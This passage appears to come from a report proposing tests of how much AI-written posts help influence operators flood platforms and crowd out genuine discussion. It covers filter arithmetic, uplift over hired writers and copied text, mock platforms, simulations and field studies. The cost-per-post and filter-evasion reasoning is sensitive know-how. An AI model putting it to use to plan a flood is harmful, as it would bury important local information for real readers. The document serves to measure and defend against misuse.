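A filter that removes 90% of the added posts reduces the number on the reader's page by less than 90%. In the example, that number falls by only 47%, from 18 to 9.5. Testers should account for this when they use published figures, such as the 53% reduction that Thomas and colleagues measured in Twitter's default search during the Moscow flood. That figure describes what readers saw, and the search may have had to push down much more than 53% of the fake tweets to produce it.

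Fake accounts also made up a much smaller share of the Moscow flood than of the invented one. They wrote only about a third of the tweets, so twenty drawn at random would include about 13 from real accounts. But the attack came in two large spikes, and a reader who searched during one of them would have seen far fewer tweets from real accounts.

The cost of a post matters as much as the filter. Suppose the operator has $18 to spend. The number of added posts that survive is

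surviving posts = budget × (1 − share removed) ÷ cost per post.

The table shows how many genuine posts an average reader would then see out of 20.

| Cost per added post | Posts that $18 buys | No filter | Filter removes 90% | Filter removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 180 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| 1 cent | 1,800 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 cents | 18,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10.5 |

A tenfold fall in the cost of a post cancels a tenfold cut in the share of posts that get past the filter. If AI made posts ten times cheaper and the platform went from removing 90% of them to removing 99%, the same budget would still get the same number of posts to readers. But AI can't cut the cost that far if most of the money goes on accounts, as it did in the estimate of what an outsider would pay to post as much as the Chinese government.

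Suppose an AI-written post costs 1 cent, nearly all of it for the account. With a 90% filter, the $18 flood takes 9.5 genuine posts from the average reader. At Musser's average of 44 cents a post for hired writers, $18 would buy only 40 posts. The filter would leave four, and the average reader would lose about 0.4 genuine posts. The uplift over hired writers is therefore about 24-fold.

But the operator could also repeat a single message 1,800 times for the same $18. If the filter catches 99% of repeated posts, the average reader loses about 1.7 genuine posts, and the model's uplift is about 6. If the filter relies only on how accounts behave, it catches both floods at the same rate, and the uplift is 1. The same model, with the same output, could therefore have an uplift of 24, 6 or 1, depending on the filter and on what testers compare it with. Copied text is the fairest comparison for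 flooding because it is the cheapest method operators already use.

The calculation doesn't account for how real readers behave. They don't see random posts, they scroll for different lengths of time, and some go looking for a different page. Verkamp and Gupta also found that the spam varied a good deal across their five political floods, so a filter that works well on one flood may not work on another. Testers should therefore report results for several filters.

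### People searching a mock platform

To find out how real people respond, testers could build a closed copy of a social media site and invite volunteers to use it. Nobody has published a test of this kind for AI models, but Roberts tested friction in a similar way, in an experiment where some Chinese students saw an error page.

The site would cover an invented town, and a computer would randomly assign each volunteer to one of three versions. The first would show only the residents' posts. The second would add whatever a fixed budget can buy using a model, and the third would instead add whatever the same budget can buy using the best alternative to a model.

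The tests of distraction and friction would need separate volunteers, because asking somebody to find an inspector's report draws attention to the accident. To test distraction, testers could let volunteers browse for as long as they liked, then ask them to write a post about whatever in the town interested them most. Testers would count how many posts mentioned the accident. They could also ask the volunteers how many residents seemed to blame the district, which would show whether the flood worked partly by making the district's critics look isolated. To test friction, testers would give the other volunteers ten minutes to find out when inspectors last visited the plant.

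If 80% of people normally find the answer and the flood reduces this to 70%, a test with about 290 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would need about 870 people, far fewer than the largest persuasion experiments. Detecting a smaller drop, from 80% to 78%, would require about 6,500 people per group.

Payment needs care because volunteers who earn money for a correct answer will search harder than most people do at home. Testers could make use of this by offering some volunteers 10p for the answer and others £2. If the flood stops only the 10p group from finding the answer, it works as Roberts's theory of censorship predicts, by putting off people who don't much want the information. If it also stops the £2 group, it is a more serious obstacle.

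This design gives the best evidence that added posts cause people to miss something, because the groups differ in nothing else. It gives weaker evidence of how large the effect would be outside the experiment. Volunteers have little reason to care about an invented town, so they are probably easier to distract than real residents. A ten-minute session also can't show what happens after a week, when friends have talked and a newspaper has covered the report. The site's designers also choose how it ranks posts, and that choice could decide the result.

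The ethical problems are manageable. Volunteers can't know beforehand that some posts are planted, so testers would need their consent to some concealment and would have to explain everything afterwards. Because the town is invented, nobody leaves with false beliefs about a real accident. Testers should keep the site off the public internet and should not use real emergencies, because people who missed a warning could come to harm.

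### Simulated users with a matched baseline

A simulation can cover many more people and much longer periods. Among published models, SimSoM is the best match for flooding. In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019) built it around the follower links of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts. Its simulated users follow simple rules and aren't language models.

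Each user in SimSoM has a feed with limited space. At every step, a user either writes a new post or reshares one from the feed, favoring posts that are appealing, recent, or popular among the accounts they follow. Every post has a quality score, and posts from fake accounts always score zero. The researchers compare the average quality of the posts real users see with the average in a version without fake accounts.

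The researchers raised the flooding setting until low-quality posts had 32 times as much exposure as authentic ones. Average quality fell to just under 70% of the baseline, a smaller drop than one might expect. In those runs, each real user had only a 1% chance of following any given fake account. When the researchers raised that chance to 10% without extra flooding, quality fell to less than half of the baseline. When they combined the 10% chance with extra flooding, it fell to 40%. Under SimSoM's rules, getting followed matters more than volume, which supports the argument that reach is the scarce resource.

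SimSoM measures quality, so in its present form it would miss the stadium posts, which are true and pleasant. Testers could adapt it fairly easily by giving every post about the accident a score of 1 and every other post a score of 0. The average score in residents' feeds would then be the share of posts about the accident, and the fall from the baseline would be the displacement.

The simulation by Olejnik and colleagues would need even less work. It would measure distraction if it also counted the topics civilians post about in the runs without operators. Anthropic could also add a scenario to its simulated campaign where the goal is to make people talk about something else.

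Simulations also let testers see steps that are usually missing from real data. Olejnik and colleagues record separately whether a post exists, whether it becomes visible and whether a civilian encounters it, so that nobody mistakes a large number of posts for a large effect. In SimSoM, about one in ten users who saw a post reshared it. If real platforms are similar, studies that rely on visible responses miss most of a post's audience.

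Simulations are limited because their rules largely determine their results. SimSoM's users reshare recent posts because its designers programmed them to. If the designers had programmed them to keep discussing old subjects, flooding would hardly work. Language models can simulate more lifelike users, but the users' behaviour may depend on the model used. Olejnik and colleagues ran preliminary versions with three families of models and warn that the content they produce may vary. Simulations are therefore better for comparing conditions, such as two filters or two budgets, than for predicting how many people a campaign would distract.

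A platform can run simulated users on its real software. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a system in which Facebook did this with bots, isolated from real users. Some bots learned to behave like scammers by earning rewards for finding suitable targets, while simpler bots played the targets. Engineers could then change the rules the bots faced and see which changes hindered the scammers.

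Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", how closely a simulation uses the real platform, from "end user realism", how closely its users resemble people. This distinction helps in choosing which of a simulation's results to trust. The number of target posts a ranking system puts in somebody's feed depends mostly on the platform, at least at first, so a system like WW could measure it well with fairly crude bots. WW couldn't settle whether a person would read those posts or scroll past them, because that depends on the person.

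Simulations don't expose anybody to manipulation, so they raise fewer ethical problems than the other designs. Their main danger is that an influence operator could use one to rehearse a campaign, especially if the simulator scores campaigns automatically and lets a model improve them quickly. The owners of such a simulator should control who can run it.

### Measuring operations that already exist

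Testers can also study operations that others have run. This is the only design that shows effects on people going about their lives. It is also ethical, unlike launching a new campaign, because the researchers add no harm.

The Clemson team measured Storm-1516's share of conversation mostly by counting posts. Patrick Warren, one of the researchers, told Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press that they also collected the full text of a large sample to make sure nothing odd was going on. This is a sensible check for anyone who relies on keywords.

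Thomas and colleagues could go further because they had Twitter's records of what people searched for and what the site showed them. During the Moscow flood, users made about 1.1 million searches in the default mode and 233,000 in the newest-first mode, so more than 80% of searches had some protection from the flood. Someone who saw only the tweets would have overestimated the damage.

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of exposure. It used data from Meta on 49 networks of fake or misleading accounts, some political and some run for profit. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the site's active adult users in the United States. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, largely because ordinary users reshared their posts.

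These networks reached 37 million people but displaced very little other political material. In the 41 days before the election, their posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political posts seen by participants who saw any of them. If each post displaced at most one other political post, the networks displaced no more than about 0.3% of the political material these participants would otherwise have seen. Even among the most exposed 1%, the figure was about 3%. A flood aimed at a single local story could displace much more of that story's coverage, and this wouldn't show up in these averages.

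Field studies include only operations that somebody has caught. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may have missed some networks and hadn't kept data on others. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the operation. Interest in the fertiliser accident, for example, would eventually fade whether or not the district posted about the stadium.

Sometimes an outside event provides a comparison. If someone cuts off an operator's servers for a day and the conversation changes, that is evidence of the operator's influence. In autumn 2026, after Ukraine struck Russian data centres, many people online claimed that this had silenced Russian bots supporting the German party AfD, among others. Their evidence included a chart with a dramatic drop, but Lead Stories' *FAKE Chart Shows Future AfD Bot Activity Drop* (2026) explains that the chart was a prediction, not a record. Graphika's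 *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* looked for a real decline and found no notable one.

The bots may still have existed, since their owners may have used servers elsewhere, but that result shows why researchers need to record a baseline before the event. Activity around a political party goes up and down every day, so almost any chart can look convincing without a baseline.

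Platforms could create better comparisons by removing fake accounts in random order rather than starting with the oldest. If a platform needed three days to delete 10,000 fake accounts, researchers could compare hashtags that happened to lose theirs on the first day with those that lost them on the third. Nobody seems to have published such a study. It would be acceptable only if the platform immediately deleted any accounts that put people in danger and didn't slow down the removals to get better data.

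None of this isolates the contribution of AI. To do that, researchers would need to study an operation that changed its methods at a known time, as DC Weekly did when it began rewriting articles with an OpenAI model, and measure whether displacement rose afterward. A rise might still have another cause, such as the operator buying more accounts in the same month.

### Objections to these tests

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that language models can't reliably stand in for people's beliefs, which casts doubt on tests that use simulated readers. As with Anthropic's simulated campaigns, this matters less for flooding than for persuasion, because testers can count the posts about the accident in a simulated reader's feed even if that reader has no beliefs. Distraction falls in between, because it depends on what readers choose to discuss. A reasonable precaution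 is to run a few conditions with real people as well, and to trust the simulation only if it ranks those conditions in the same order.

Another objection is that a developer couldn't fix a bad result by training the model to refuse. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests for help with making a biological weapon. But flooding a hashtag requires only ordinary writing in bulk, and a model that refused to produce that would be useless to honest customers.

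A developer could still look for customers who request hundreds of posts in different invented voices, limit how fast new customers can generate posts, or warn platforms before it releases a model that defeats their filters. These measures only work for models that the developer hosts. For an open model that anybody can download, a bad result would mainly be a warning to platforms, which could prepare just as well by testing the models already available.

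The hashtag example supports a third objection, that the results depend more on the platform than on the model. With posts at 1 cent each, improving the filter from 90% to 99% cut the number of genuine posts lost from 9.5 to 1.7. Switching to a model that writes better might change nothing. A developer who published a single "flooding score" would therefore mostly be describing the filter it had chosen. A grid of results for several filters and budgets would be more informative. If one model did better than another throughout the grid, the difference could be attributed to the models, but if the order kept changing, there would be no general ranking to report.

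There is also no agreed threshold for how much displacement is dangerous, and one can't be set on scientific grounds alone. Losing 5% of the posts about a contaminated water supply could be serious, even though losing half the posts about a football match would be harmless. A ratio doesn't help much either, because an uplift of 24 may mean only that a tiny effect became a small one. For now, testers could report comparisons that don't need a threshold, such as whether a new model displaces more than the last one for the same money, or how much an operator would have to spend before the average reader lost half the target posts. People could then debate whether that sum was worryingly low.

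Publishing the tests might help operators. A table showing which cheap models displace the most posts per dollar would help them choose one, although an operator with $18 could find much of this out for himself. The details that make a flood hard to catch are more sensitive. Thomas and colleagues withheld the naming patterns they used to recognise fake accounts, and Ahlgren and colleagues withheld how Facebook impedes scammers. Both papers are still useful without these details. Testers could similarly publish the outcomes, the budgets and their filters' error rates, but withhold the prompts, the software that ran the accounts and the exact detection rules. Outsiders then couldn't fully check the results, so somebody independent, such as the UK AI Security Institute, should see the rest in confidence.

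### Who should run the tests

Because so much depends on the platform, there is a good case for platforms to run these tests instead of AI developers. They have the real ranking systems and filters, and they can act on the results by limiting new accounts or changing how a page sorts posts. They are also the only ones who know what people saw. Appel and colleagues point out that outside researchers have usually had to guess at exposure from things like who follows an account. That is becoming harder as researchers face growing barriers to the data they need, according to the *Annual Report* (2026) of OSoMe, Indiana University's social media observatory.

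Schroeder and colleagues propose a similar division, in which platforms would run realistic simulations of AI swarms before elections and developers would run standard tests of how persuasive their models are. The proposal is sensible but incomplete, and WW shows that a large platform can build such a simulation.

However, a platform has little reason to publicise how easily somebody could flood it. In Appel and colleagues' study, Meta decided which accounts belonged to the networks, so even outside researchers with unusual access depended on the company's judgement. Each platform also sees only its own users. If a flood drives people from one site to another, the first will record a loss of discussion when the discussion has only moved. And a platform can test only the models it can get, usually after their release.

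A developer knows what a new model can do before platforms do. It can't measure displacement on another company's platform, but it can measure the things it controls, such as what a post costs, how much the wording varies and how many accounts the model can run without human help. It could then give a platform a standard batch of posts from the unreleased model, mixed with human-written and copied ones. The platform would run the batch in a closed copy of its site and report what share its filter removed and how many fewer target posts simulated readers saw. Neither company would have to reveal how its system works. No developer and platform have announced such an arrangement, and competition could make it difficult, since some companies own both models and platforms.

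Search engines and chatbots need their own tests, because the company that runs them controls what people find. The Global Disinformation Index has already tried automatically asking chatbots about subjects that mainstream news barely covers. A developer could repeat such questions every week and record how often the answers include a particular reliable source. If that source appeared less often after a burst of new websites, that would be a sign of displacement, which the developer could detect without social media data.

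Institutions that have to read everything they receive could run a test themselves. The fertiliser town's district government could copy the system it uses for public consultations, add several thousand generated comments to the copy, and time its staff as they look for the 200 from residents. The comments would cost a few dollars, and the test would take a few days of staff time.
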